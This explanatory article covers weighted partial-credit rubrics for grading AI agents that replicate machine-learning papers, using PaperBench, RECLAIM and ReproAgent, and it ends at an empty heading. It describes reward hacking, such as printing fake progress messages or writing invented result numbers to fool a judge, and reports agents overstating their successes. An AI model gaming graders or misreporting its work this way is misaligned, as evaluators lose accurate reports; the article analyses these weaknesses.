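# Hierarchical partial-credit rubrics for grading machine-learning replication and experiment tasks

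## How a weighted rubric turns a research attempt into a score

A hierarchical partial-credit rubric is a scheme for grading work too large to mark simply right or wrong. It breaks a task into a tree of smaller requirements, weights each one, and turns the requirements an attempt meets into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers use such rubrics to grade AI agents, which are language models that can write files, run programs and look things up for hours without human help. A typical task is to replicate the results of a published machine-learning paper. Developers have also begun to use the scores in training, which leads agents to do more of whatever raises them.

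Rubrics come from educational measurement, as Chen, Han and colleagues recount in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models. A teacher can give one overall grade, mark several qualities on a scale, or check whether each statement in a list is true of the work. Chen and colleagues call the statements in such a list atomic criteria, and replication rubrics usually have them at the bottom of the tree.

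### Why graders split a replication into parts

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's set of twenty papers with author-approved rubrics. The agent may read the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not look at their code. It has to write its own code, along with one script that runs everything. The graders copy the submission to a clean machine and run that script. A number in the agent's files earns no credit unless this run produces it. A human expert would need at least several days per paper.

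Agents seldom complete a replication. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) picked one result from each of 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and had four agents try to reproduce it. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that came with code, data and a trained model. The best rate was 27% where the agent had to train the model itself and 15% where it had no code to start from. *RECLAIM* left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so these rates probably understate what the strongest agents can do. *PaperBenchX* (UniPat AI, 2026) tested models of that class, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 93 papers from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. The best of ten configurations earned more than 90% of the marks on 13 papers, and no configuration did so on 71 papers. People also fail at replication. *RECLAIM* cites one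 long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without the original code.

In contrast, *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reports that twelve runs over four papers matched all 158 of their recorded targets. But the agent chooses the targets itself and decides how to judge each output, and repeated runs divided the same paper differently. The result also covers only four papers, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would meet targets set by someone else.

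When complete success is rare, a pass rate also hides much of the difference in ability between agents. Among the papers in RECLAIM that required training a model, the four agents' success rates ranged from 15% to 27%. The two best agents achieved at least a partial result that the grader could verify on 22 and 23 of 33 papers, while the weakest did so on 9.

Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt by hand. Agents' own reports are not a reliable substitute. Across RECLAIM's 400 combinations of agent and paper, the agents claimed 128 successes, while the grader, a separate language model reading logs and outputs, confirmed 73. Some agents overstated their successes and others understated them. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the grader counted 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the grader counted 27.

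Splitting the task makes it manageable to check. Starace and colleagues kept dividing requirements until, by their estimate, an expert who knew the paper could check any one of them in under fifteen minutes. A language model acting as judge can also answer a narrow question ("has this evaluation been run on all the datasets?") more easily than a broad one ("is this a good replication?"). A tree also helps with diagnosis, as *AutoSOTA* (2026) says of its own rubrics, because when a replication fails, the path down to the failed requirement shows where the problem arose.

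Other benchmarks grade on one final metric instead of a rubric. RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems from 2024, supplies a scoring function for most of them that measures the agent's performance directly. MLE-bench (2024) takes its tasks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and compares each submission with the competition's historical leaderboard. A single metric suits tasks where the goal is to improve one number as much as possible by any honest method. It suits replication less well, because a paper usually makes several claims and the agent has to replicate the method too. An agent can also reach a plausible number by running the wrong experiment, which Salunkhe and colleagues recorded as the main failure in 46 of their runs.

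### The scoring rule

Marking starts at the bottom. A leaf requirement, a single gradable statement at the end of a branch, scores 1 if the submission meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Each parent then takes the weighted average of its children:

score of parent = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is a child's score and w is its weight. Applying the rule level by level up the tree gives the root's score, which is the final mark. Starace and colleagues call it the Replication Score and express it as a percentage.

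A weight only compares a requirement with its siblings under the same parent. In PaperBench, it reflects how important the requirement is to the paper, not necessarily how hard it is to meet. Someone has to judge that importance, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be just as valid.

A leaf's effective weight is its share of the final score, which is hard to see from the local weights in a large tree. To calculate it, you divide each weight on the path from the root to the leaf by the total weight of that node and its siblings, then multiply the resulting fractions. The effective weights of all the leaves add up to 1. The final score is the sum of each leaf's effective weight times its score, which is how UniPat AI writes the rule for PaperBenchX, where a leaf may also score between 0 and 1. If a leaf is split into ten child leaves, they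 share its effective weight, so the number of leaves in a branch is a poor guide to the branch's value.

Suppose a rubric covers a paper's two claims, A with weight 2 and B with weight 1. Each claim has three leaves: the code for the experiment looks correct (weight 5), the code ran (weight 3), and the output agrees with the paper (weight 2). An agent writes all the code, runs only the experiment for claim A, and matches neither result.

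| Leaf | Effective weight | Leaf score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, code | 2/3 × 5/10 = 0.333 | 1 | 0.333 |
| A, execution | 2/3 × 3/10 = 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |
| A, result | 2/3 × 2/10 = 0.133 | 0 | 0 |
| B, code | 1/3 × 5/10 = 0.167 | 1 | 0.167 |
| B, execution | 1/3 × 3/10 = 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, result | 1/3 × 2/10 = 0.067 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.000** | | **0.70** |

The attempt scores 0.70. All-or-nothing scoring, which gives a mark only when every required part succeeds, gives it 0, the same as an empty folder. Both scores are correct, since the 0.70 measures how much of the listed work the agent did and the 0 shows that it replicated nothing. But the 0.70 depends heavily on the weights, which are 5 for code, 3 for execution and 2 for results. If code carried 2 and results 5, the same attempt would score 0.40.

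Full-completion and partial-credit scores can also rank agents differently. The leaderboard for *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark from UC Berkeley RDI and the RDI Foundation that covers general professional tasks rather than replication, lists both. Its leader in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, fully completed 45.9% of the tasks and averaged 77.4% with partial credit. Further down, GPT-5.6 Sol completed more tasks than GLM 5.3 (30.3% against 26.2%) but had a lower partial-credit score (48.4% against 54.4%). Someone who needs finished work would choose GPT-5.6 Sol, though GLM 5.3 might be preferable for someone who plans to finish the work by hand.

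### From score to training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make behaviour that led to high reward more likely. It optimises only for expected reward. A rubric score is already a number, so it can serve directly as the reward. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a replication agent this way in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*.

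They used a variant of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Older methods train a second model, the critic, to predict how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO does without one, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains: it samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares them with each other. Each attempt gets an advantage,

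advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The advantage belongs to the attempt as a whole. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) points out that GRPO therefore cannot pick out which part of an attempt earned the reward. For a replication that went on for hours, the good decisions and the bad ones all get the same push.

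Now suppose every attempt in the group scores 0. The mean is also 0, so each reward minus the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model's parameters do not change. (The standard deviation is 0 as well, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the general result that a task contributes nothing to the update whenever all attempts in its group receive the same reward, whether the task was too hard or too easy.

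With all-or-nothing rewards on hard tasks, most groups of attempts contain no success and so give the agent nothing to learn from. If an agent completes a task once in a hundred tries, and the tries are independent, a group of eight contains no success with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%. This is a bigger problem for replication attempts than for short arithmetic questions, because each attempt costs much more. RECLAIM's runs cost $12.21 each on average, with fairly cheap models, so a failed group of eight at that price would waste nearly $100.

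Partial credit separates attempts that all-or-nothing scoring treats as equal. Take four attempts at the toy paper: the one in the table (0.70), one with all the code but no runs (0.50), one with only the code for claim A (0.33), and an empty one (0). All-or-nothing scoring gives all four a zero, so training makes no update. Under the rubric, the mean is 0.38 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the advantages are about +1.23, +0.45, −0.19 and −1.49. These push the agent towards writing the code and running it, which is a sensible place to start because an agent that never runs its code will never match a result.

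Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, ran into the problem when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Kaggle tasks. They could use only tasks on which the untrained model produced at least one valid solution in 128 tries, because training needed some success to build on. Even on these tasks, a program that failed only at the last step, saving its output in the right place, got the same final test score as one that could not load the data. They therefore gave partial credit for importing libraries, loading data, building the model, training it and running it on the test set. The trained model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, by an average of 22% across twelve tasks. Their method also changed how training treats slow-running programs, so the gain can't all be attributed to the partial credit.

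Partial credit can let an agent collect marks for the steps without producing the outcome. In the toy rubric, code and execution carry 80% of the marks, and an attempt that replicates claim A completely but ignores claim B scores 0.67, less than the 0.70 for an attempt that replicated nothing. GRPO makes this problem worse, because a leaf that every attempt in the group fails adds zero to all their scores and so has no effect on the comparison. In the group of four above, the result leaves had no influence on the update. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already noted that badly chosen intermediate rewards can change which behaviour is optimal. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, and Starace and colleagues say they cannot yet rule out such loopholes in their own rubrics. Yang and colleagues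 took two precautions. They based step credit on progress messages that the program prints, and had a separate, frozen copy of the model insert those messages, because the agent in training could otherwise have gained credit by printing "loaded data" without loading any. They also kept the credit small. A failed program starts at −10 and gains 0.1 per step, while one that runs to the end gets its true score, generally between −1 and 1, so completing steps adds far less reward than finishing. A rubric designer can get a similar effect by giving results more weight, or with a gate, a rule that withholds credit for one requirement unless another is also met.

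## PaperBench: author-approved rubrics for twenty papers

PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues released in April 2025, has a narrow gate of this kind. A submission without the script that runs its code scores zero on every leaf about running the code or matching the paper's results, but it can still earn full marks on the leaves about the code itself. Based on an estimate from the published results, those leaves carry a little over half of the total score, so an agent can earn up to that much without the script.

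### Choosing the papers and writing the rubrics

All twenty papers were selected for a talk or a spotlight at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They span twelve topics, including deep reinforcement learning, robustness and probabilistic methods. Starace and colleagues used GPT-4o for a first screening and then read the remaining candidates. They dropped pure theory, papers that mainly present software, and papers whose experiments need several machines, new data from human participants or a closed model such as GPT-4. They also required enough detail to replicate the work from the text. They approached 42 authors, of whom 20 agreed to help. The selected papers are probably easier to replicate than most work of similar ambition, since each paper's experiments can run on one machine and each has an author who was willing to answer questions.

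Two research engineers drafted each rubric and took it through several rounds of internal review. An original author of the paper then checked it under a formal agreement, often over several more rounds. Each rubric took weeks to complete and many tens of hours of labour. Where the paper was ambiguous, the author's clarification went into an addendum that the agent also receives. Some papers have a second addendum with reference information for the judge only. Starace and colleagues tried having models such as o1 write entire rubrics and found the results unreliable. They also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics well enough.

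The rubrics are very detailed. In the rubric for a paper on functional reward encodings, a reinforcement learning method, the root requirement is that the paper has been reproduced. One branch below the root covers the necessary methods, which narrows to the model's architecture, then to an encoder-decoder network, then to the encoder. A leaf five levels below the root specifies how the encoder should sort a reward into 32 bins, including the arithmetic.

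Grading at this level is expensive. With o3-mini as the judge it cost about $66 per submission, so Starace and colleagues tried cutting the tree short and having the judge give each remaining branch a single mark between 0 and 1. They report the effect on one submission, for a paper whose rubric has 361 leaves:

| Requirements graded | Score from the judge |
|---|---|
| 361 (full rubric) | 0.25 |
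| 90 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.93 |

Grading 30 branches cost a tenth as much and gave nearly the same score. But when the judge graded the whole replication at once, it gave almost full marks to an attempt that met about a quarter of the weighted requirements. These results come from one submission and an experimental version of the judge, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but they support asking the judge narrow questions.

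### From submission to score

The agent starts with the paper, the addendum and a page or two of instructions. It does not see the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper what needs replicating. Starace and colleagues withheld the rubric to stop agents from tailoring their work to the grading criteria.

The agent can still learn a fair amount about the grading from its instructions. It gets partial credit, weighted by importance to the paper's main contributions, and a mistake in one part loses only the marks for that part. Results need only follow the paper's general trends, within a reasonable margin of error, and experiments that appear only in an appendix don't count. In a worked example, based on an imaginary paper about counting the letter r in "strawberry", the grader marks the implementation, the execution and the result separately. The instructions don't state how much each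 of these three kinds of credit is worth.

It is hard to tell whether this influenced the agents. Most models with the basic set-up ended their attempts early, and the reason they usually gave was that they had been asked for only a partial reproduction. Their instructions were actually to use all the available time unless they had replicated every core contribution. The promise of partial credit may have encouraged the misreading, but Starace and colleagues did not test that.

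For the 2025 experiments, each agent got up to 12 hours, one Nvidia A10 graphics processor (GPU), internet access and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models. Each paper comes with a blacklist of websites, including the original code and any online replications. After each run, a simple program searched the agent's logs for blacklisted addresses, and people reviewed the matches. They disqualified 10 of 646 runs, which scored zero.

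The agent submits a repository of at most 1 GB with a script, reproduce.sh, that runs everything. The script then runs on a fresh machine that also has an A10 GPU, producing a log and any files the code creates. This fresh run prevents the agent from getting credit for results it typed in by hand or experiments that worked only on its own machine.

The instructions allow the script seven days. Starace and colleagues capped it at 12 hours in their experiments, and no script needed that long. The average run took 5.5 minutes, counting both scripts that crashed and scripts that finished. That is very short for papers that typically train or test several models on several datasets, so most submissions can't have come close to running the full set of experiments.

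The judge then grades the leaves one by one. For each leaf it receives the paper, the addenda, some of the preceding requirements for context, and files from the submission. If the files are too long to fit, it first ranks them by relevance and reads up to ten. (Starace and colleagues checked the judge against human graders in a separate test set, JudgeEval.)

### What the judge sees for each kind of leaf

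Every leaf belongs to one of three types, and the type determines which files the judge may look at.

| Files | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | yes | yes | yes |
| Source code | yes | yes | no |
| reproduce.sh | yes | yes | yes |
| Log of the reproduction run | no | yes | yes |
| Files the run created or changed | no | no | yes |

Starace and colleagues give an example of each type of leaf, and all three appear to come from the rubric for a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget after an update. The Code Development leaf requires code that gets a particular model's predictions on a test set, marks them by exact match and uses the results to build two datasets. The Execution leaf requires the replication to have run one version of the forecasting method on every combination of model, dataset and training set-up in one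 of the paper's tables, and to have recorded the F1 scores (F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses). The Result Match leaf requires those scores to show that removing one component makes the method worse on average in every set-up. A replication could pass this leaf with F1 scores that differ from the paper's, because the leaf concerns the direction of the effect.

A Code Development leaf passes if the source code appears to implement the requirement correctly. The judge does not see the log for these leaves, so it cannot check whether the program crashed. This can be fair to the agent, since a missing software package might crash a program whose method is correct. But code that looks right and fails for a more serious reason can also pass.

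When grading Result Match leaves, the judge sees the outputs but not the source code that produced them. Files count only if their timestamps are later than the start of the reproduction run, which excludes anything left over from the attempt. But a program could write invented numbers to a new file during the run. Unless reproduce.sh itself showed that the numbers were invented, the judge would have little evidence beyond the log and the plausibility of the numbers. The program would presumably fail its Code Development leaves, but the scoring rule would not then remove the marks for results. Starace and colleagues call for future work that tests judges on deliberately deceptive submissions.

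Starace and colleagues accept that a rubric could consist only of Result Match leaves, since replicating a paper means matching its results. They added the other two types, Execution and Code Development, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve. Results are especially hard to match, so an agent can earn Execution marks for running the experiments behind them, and Code Development marks for writing code that it then fails to run properly.

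Starace and colleagues also considered grading code alone, since a correct implementation would run and give the expected results. In practice, nobody can fully determine whether code is correct without running it. This is a good reason to grade execution and results as well. It is also a reason for caution about the Code Development marks, which rely on the kind of inspection that Starace and colleagues consider insufficient.

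### What the 2025 agents scored

Starace and colleagues tested six models, generally with three runs on each paper. Those models are long out of date. *AgentTime* (October 2026), a study of whether agents can estimate their own running time, reports PaperBench averages between 31.8% and 40.1% on a handful of runs. Starace and colleagues' 2025 results are still useful because they break the scores down by leaf type.

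An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the program that prompts the model and carries out its commands. The BasicAgent scaffold let the model end its attempt at any time. IterativeAgent removed that option and instructed the model at every turn to take only the next step. All figures below are percentages, and each of the last three columns gives the score on one type of leaf.

| Agent | Replication Score | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
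|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best human of three attempts, three papers | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

The remaining models did worse. With BasicAgent, DeepSeek-R1 got 6.0%, GPT-4o 4.1%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 3.2% and o3-mini 2.6%, and none scored above 0.4% on results.

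Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned nearly all of its 21.0% Replication Score for code that looked right. It matched less than 1% of the results, by weight, so the score doesn't mean that it replicated about a fifth of each paper. Starace and colleagues similarly concluded that the models in general could write a lot of code but were poor at integrating it, testing it and getting it to run.

In the two rows for o1 with a 12-hour limit, switching scaffolds raised the overall score from 13.2% to 24.4%, even though the Result Match score stayed at zero. The Code Development score more than doubled and the Execution score fell by less than the margin of error, so the whole gain came from more code. That is still some progress, since an agent has to write an experiment before it can run it. But someone who saw only the overall scores might well conclude that the new scaffold had made o1 nearly twice as good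 at replication.

Claude's score, by contrast, fell from 21.0% to 16.1% under IterativeAgent, so which of the two models scores higher depends on the scaffold. Starace and colleagues suspect that their prompt tuning suited OpenAI's reasoning models.

Results also varied a lot between runs of the same agent on the same paper. On a paper about neural networks for solving physics equations, o1 with IterativeAgent scored 21.4%, 0% and 28.9% in three runs. On another, o3-mini scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4%, although its average over all the papers was 8.5%. A score from one run on one paper is therefore weak evidence of an agent's overall ability. The averages over twenty papers are much steadier, with standard errors below one point.

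### The human baseline

For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. The participants made three independent attempts at each of four papers and were assigned to the papers they felt most confident about. They worked part-time over four weeks, usually with one A10 GPU, and could use ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. After the first week, the graders marked all three attempts at each paper, and only the best one continued.

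On the three papers for which the work reached 48 hours, the best of three human attempts at each averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because o1's figure is an average over all its attempts. Even so, specialists with 48 hours, a GPU and AI assistants got only 8.9% of the marks for results, which shows how hard the task is.

Starace and colleagues saved o1's work every hour during a 36-hour run and graded five of the snapshots. Early on, o1 scored higher than the humans, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. The humans started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and overtook o1 after about a day.

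Between the 12-hour and 36-hour limits, o1's code score did not improve (43.3% against 42.4%). Its Execution score rose from 4.5% to 7.4%, which could be noise, and its Result Match score rose from 0.0% to 1.4%. If those gains are real, o1 used the extra day to bring its replications closer to completion, which earned it 1.6 points. Switching from BasicAgent to IterativeAgent had earned it 11.2 points for code alone.

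### How much of the score the code carries

Starace and colleagues report that of the 8,316 leaves, 3,674 (44%) are Code Development, 4,076 (49%) are Execution and 566 (7%) are Result Match. These percentages are not shares of the score, partly because the number of leaves in a branch does not determine its weight, and partly because the rubrics differ greatly in size.

The physics paper has 1,963 leaves, nearly a quarter of the total, and 1,815 of them are Execution leaves. The smallest rubric has 69 leaves. Both papers count equally towards an agent's average, so a typical leaf in the small rubric moves that average about 28 times as much as a typical leaf in the large one. Averaging the share of each leaf type across papers gives a split of 53% Code Development, 33% Execution and 14% Result Match. The mix varies widely between papers, with Code Development making up 95% of the leaves for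 the paper on forgetting and 6% for the physics paper.

These are still counts and not weights, but the scores make it possible to estimate the weight of code. Let c, e and r be the shares of the total weight that belong to Code Development, Execution and Result Match, so that c + e + r = 1. The Replication Score is then

Replication Score = c × (code score) + e × (execution score) + r × (result score)

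For Claude 3.5 Sonnet with BasicAgent, this gives

21.0 = 35.4c + 1.8e + 0.7r

There are too many unknowns to solve for c exactly, but Claude's scores for execution and results are both so low that the split of the remaining weight between them barely affects the answer. c is (21.0 − 1.8) / (35.4 − 1.8), or 57%, if all of that weight belongs to execution, and (21.0 − 0.7) / (35.4 − 0.7), or 59%, if it all belongs to results. The same calculation for o1 with IterativeAgent gives 51% to 56%.

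So code carries somewhat more than half of the weight, probably between 51% and 59%. This is an estimate; Starace and colleagues do not report the figure. The equation is exact for a single paper if each type's score uses the full rubric's leaf weights, but only approximate for an average over papers that divide their weight differently. The o1 scores by type also come from two runs per paper, while the overall score comes from three. The other results for these two models are consistent with the estimate: Claude with IterativeAgent gives 57%, and o1's 36-hour run gives 53% to 60%.

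The method can't separate the weight of execution from the weight of results, because no model scored high enough on either. Results might carry 14% of the weight, which is their average share of the leaves, or considerably more or less.

A submission that passed every Code Development leaf but whose code never ran would score between 51% and 59% on PaperBench without replicating any results. That is higher than the human baseline of 41.4% and about twice the best model score from 2025.

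The humans attempted only three of the papers, and the weights on those may be different. Putting the human scores into the same equation gives code 40% to 51% of the weight on those three, which is also what perfect but unexecuted code would score. The humans, who ran their experiments and matched some results, scored 41.4%. The unexecuted code would score lower than that only if results carried less than about 5% of the weight on those papers, so it would probably still score higher, though perhaps narrowly.

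Anyone who could write flawless code could presumably run it, so a more realistic case is the code the humans actually wrote, submitted without the script that runs it. Their 72.4% on code would then give them between 29% and 37% overall, still more than the 26.6% that o1 got on the same papers with everything counted.

### Whether the weights are reasonable

Starace and colleagues could defend these numbers. The weights reflect importance and were approved by an original author, and an agent with limited time scores higher by putting the main experiment before a minor one. Partial credit also shows progress when a replication is incomplete.

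The 2025 results support the point about visible progress. If only Result Match leaves counted, every model with a 12-hour limit would have scored below 1%, and even the human experts would have scored only 8.9%. The benchmark could not have distinguished o1 from GPT-4o, so it would have been almost useless for tracking improvement in 2025.

The point about importance is less convincing as a defence of code's large share. It explains why one experiment should count for more than another, but not why an experiment's code should count for more than its result, when Starace and colleagues themselves say that replication means matching results. The share may not have been deliberate. Because weights only compare siblings, a branch about implementing the methods can hold a lot of weight without anyone having decided what code should be worth across the whole tree.

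The choice of weights has little effect on how the 2025 agents rank. With BasicAgent, Claude would lose its lead over o1 only if execution carried more than four times as much weight as code. With IterativeAgent, o1 would lose its lead over Claude only if results carried at least 79% of the weight. The weights affect the scores themselves much more. If code had 20% of the weight, execution 30% and results 50%, o1 with IterativeAgent would score 10% instead of 24.4%, and the best human attempts would score 25% instead of 41.4%.

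Even with different weights, an agent could still earn code marks for an experiment that never works. Preventing this requires knowing which earlier requirements each result depends on. Later requirements under a parent generally depend on earlier ones, but the rubrics don't record which ones. Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics could use dependency graphs to record them.

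## PaperBench Code-Dev and agents built to raise the score

Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark. It uses the same twenty papers but skips the reproduction run. The judge reads the source code and grades only the rubric's Code Development leaves.

### What the cheaper version saves and what it misses

Grading on Code-Dev costs about $10 per paper instead of $66, and the agent doesn't need a GPU. Starace and colleagues expected attempts to take half as long because there are no experiments to run, which would cut the cost of o1's attempts at all twenty papers from about $8,000 to $4,000.

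In exchange, Code-Dev gives no direct evidence that the code works. For o1, the correlation between Code-Dev scores and full scores was 0.48, and the best-fitting line was

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

with both scores as fractions. The line fits o1's averages, since its 43.4% on Code-Dev corresponds to about 24.5% on the full benchmark. But a correlation of 0.48 means that Code-Dev accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in o1's full scores. This is surprisingly low when code carries over half the weight of the full score. Some of the mismatch is probably noise between runs.

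The correlation comes from one model, so it doesn't show how well Code-Dev ranks different agents. The 2025 results are mildly encouraging, since code scores ranked the four Claude and o1 agents with a 12-hour limit in the same order as their full scores did. But code scores would not have shown o1's small gain from the 36-hour limit. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a rough first indication of how an agent would do on the full benchmark.

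Many developers have reported Code-Dev scores anyway. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists results for earlier systems that turn papers into code: 45.1% for PaperCoder, 49.2% for AutoP2C, 49.6% for AutoReproduce, 63.2% for Deep-Reproducer and 73.5% for DeepCode. The ReproAgent system scored 73.7%. The best human attempts in 2025 scored 72.4% on code, but on only three papers. Part of the rise comes from better models. PaperCoder used o3-mini, Deep-Reproducer used GPT-5, and DeepCode and ReproAgent used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

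### How ReproAgent works

ReproAgent is a program that takes an existing model through four stages: preparing, planning, writing code and repairing it. Hu and colleagues designed it to keep details of the paper being replicated from getting lost during a long attempt. They often saw agents produce code that ran and even gave plausible results but used a generic training loop instead of the paper's algorithm.

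The model first goes through the paper section by section and lists what has to exist in the code, such as a loss function, a training setting or a metric. With Gemini-3-Flash, this gave about 34 requirements per paper. For a paper on fine-tuning reinforcement-learning agents, one requirement is to implement elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most in earlier training. To meet it, the code must estimate how much each parameter matters, add the penalty to the loss, and set the penalty's default strength to 10,000.

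Papers also leave out details, so the program looks for code from related work that the paper cites. It still can't use the authors' own code. It then assigns every requirement to particular files and freezes the plan, which Hu and colleagues call a contract. For each file it writes, the model must record which requirements the file meets and where. A review step then marks each requirement as passed, missing, in the wrong place or inconsistent with the paper. Separately, the program installs and runs the code to catch crashes. If either check fails, the model repairs the affected files, for up to five rounds.

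ReproAgent in effect writes its own rubric. It draws up its list from the paper alone, without seeing the real rubric, but both consist of specific statements that a language model checks against the code. A careful engineer might well work from a similar checklist, but it is also very good preparation for a test in which another language model grades the code this way.

Hu and colleagues made these design choices themselves and did not train the model inside ReproAgent. Their work can therefore show how a benchmark influences what developers build, but not whether a model rewarded with rubric marks would learn to pursue them.

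An example from Hu and colleagues shows how much Code-Dev relies on the judge's reading of the code. It comes from a paper on adapting image models with masks, which compares its method with four baselines called PAD, NARROW, MEDIUM and FULL. According to Hu and colleagues, the list of requirements kept these baselines in the code. The function they print names all four but gives them identical settings, so any real difference between them must be elsewhere in the repository. Running the experiments could reveal whether the baselines behave differently, but on Code-Dev the judge has to work that out from the source.

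### What raised ReproAgent's score

ReproAgent's lead over DeepCode is 0.2 points, which is too small to matter. Each system scored higher on ten of the twenty papers. Hu and colleagues ran ReproAgent once per paper, while DeepCode's score averages three runs per paper, with a typical standard error of 2.8 points on each.

The comparisons with simpler agents show much larger gains, but they mix the two versions of the benchmark. In the paper-by-paper comparison for Claude, ReproAgent beats BasicAgent by 53.9 points. BasicAgent's average there is 19.8%, which looks like a score on the full benchmark, while the same agent's code score is 35.4% in an appendix. The gap in code scores is therefore about 38 points, and some of that must come from the model, since BasicAgent used the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

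The comparison on Gemini-3-Flash has the same problem. ReproAgent scored 39.7% and an agent called AiScientist scored 30.5%, a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to the contract. But AiScientist's score is for the full benchmark. If it did at least as well on code as on everything else, and code carries 51% to 59% of the weight, its score on code alone could be anywhere from about 31% to 60%, so it may well have written better code than ReproAgent.

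Hu and colleagues also tested ReproAgent with parts removed, again on Gemini-3-Flash:

| Version | Code-Dev score | Tokens used per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39.7% | 17.5 million |
| Without the list of requirements | 25.6% | 4.4 million |
| Without code from related work | 21.6% | 4.0 million |

The full system won on all twenty papers, so its advantage is probably real. The cause is less clear, because the reduced versions used only about a quarter as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), even though Hu and colleagues set the same maximum number of repair rounds for every version. Some of the drop in score could come from the reduced versions doing less work overall.

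The result for related code is especially hard to take at face value. In the full runs, the median number of related repositories that ReproAgent prepared for a paper was zero. For a paper on adapting models at test time, the part of the plan covering the main method used no outside code, yet turning off the search for related code cut the score from 54.9% to 23.8%. Something other than the borrowed code must explain at least part of the drop.

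Changing the model had a bigger effect than removing either part. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Gemini-3-Flash, the same system gained 34 points.

Executable knowledge graphs, proposed in 2025, also draw on related work by giving replication agents a store of techniques and code snippets from other papers.

### Agents scored on the full benchmark

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents AiScientist, in which a coordinator model hands work to specialists that read the paper, set priorities, write code or run experiments. They communicate mainly through shared files, including a running log of experiments and failures, so later specialists can see what earlier ones tried. Removing this system of shared files lowered the PaperBench score by 6.4 points.

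*CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach closer to ReproAgent's. The system first turns the paper being replicated into a structured specification of what the code must do and how to evaluate it. A strong model then plans the work from the specification, and cheaper models write the parts.

Both groups used the full benchmark, with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 24 hours per paper. The costs in the table cover the agent's work but not grading.

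| Agent | Model | Full score | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent | Gemini-3-Flash | 19.3% | $6.25 |
| IterativeAgent | Gemini-3-Flash | 20.6% | $27.44 |
| AiScientist | Gemini-3-Flash | 30.5% | $15.67 |
| BasicAgent | GLM-5 | 22.6% | $4.90 |
| IterativeAgent | GLM-5 | 22.4% | $54.90 |
| AiScientist | GLM-5 | 33.7% | $12.20 |
| CLEAR | GLM-5 | 26.4% | $11.95 |
| CLEAR | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | $7.91 |
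| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 29.5% | $33.05 |

AiScientist beat the simpler agents by about 10 points with each model. It also beat Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, though Codex ran a different model. Liu and colleagues emphasise that CLEAR costs 35% less than AiScientist and scores 89% as high, but this compares CLEAR on Claude with AiScientist on GLM-5. When both use GLM-5, CLEAR scores 7.3 points lower and costs only 25 cents less per paper.

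CLEAR provides better evidence than ReproAgent that writing out the requirements first is useful. Without the specification, CLEAR's score on the full benchmark fell from 29.9% to 24.1%. That version used about 50% more tokens, so the drop can't be due to a smaller token budget.

Chen and colleagues also tested AiScientist on 22 Kaggle competitions, where the score depends on a program's predictions rather than the quality of its code. It reached medal standard in 82% of them, against 68% for Codex. Without the shared files, it still submitted valid entries about as often, but its medal rate fell by 32 percentage points. The shared files therefore seem to improve AiScientist's results, not just add to the output a judge reads.

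### PaperBench in OpenAI's system cards

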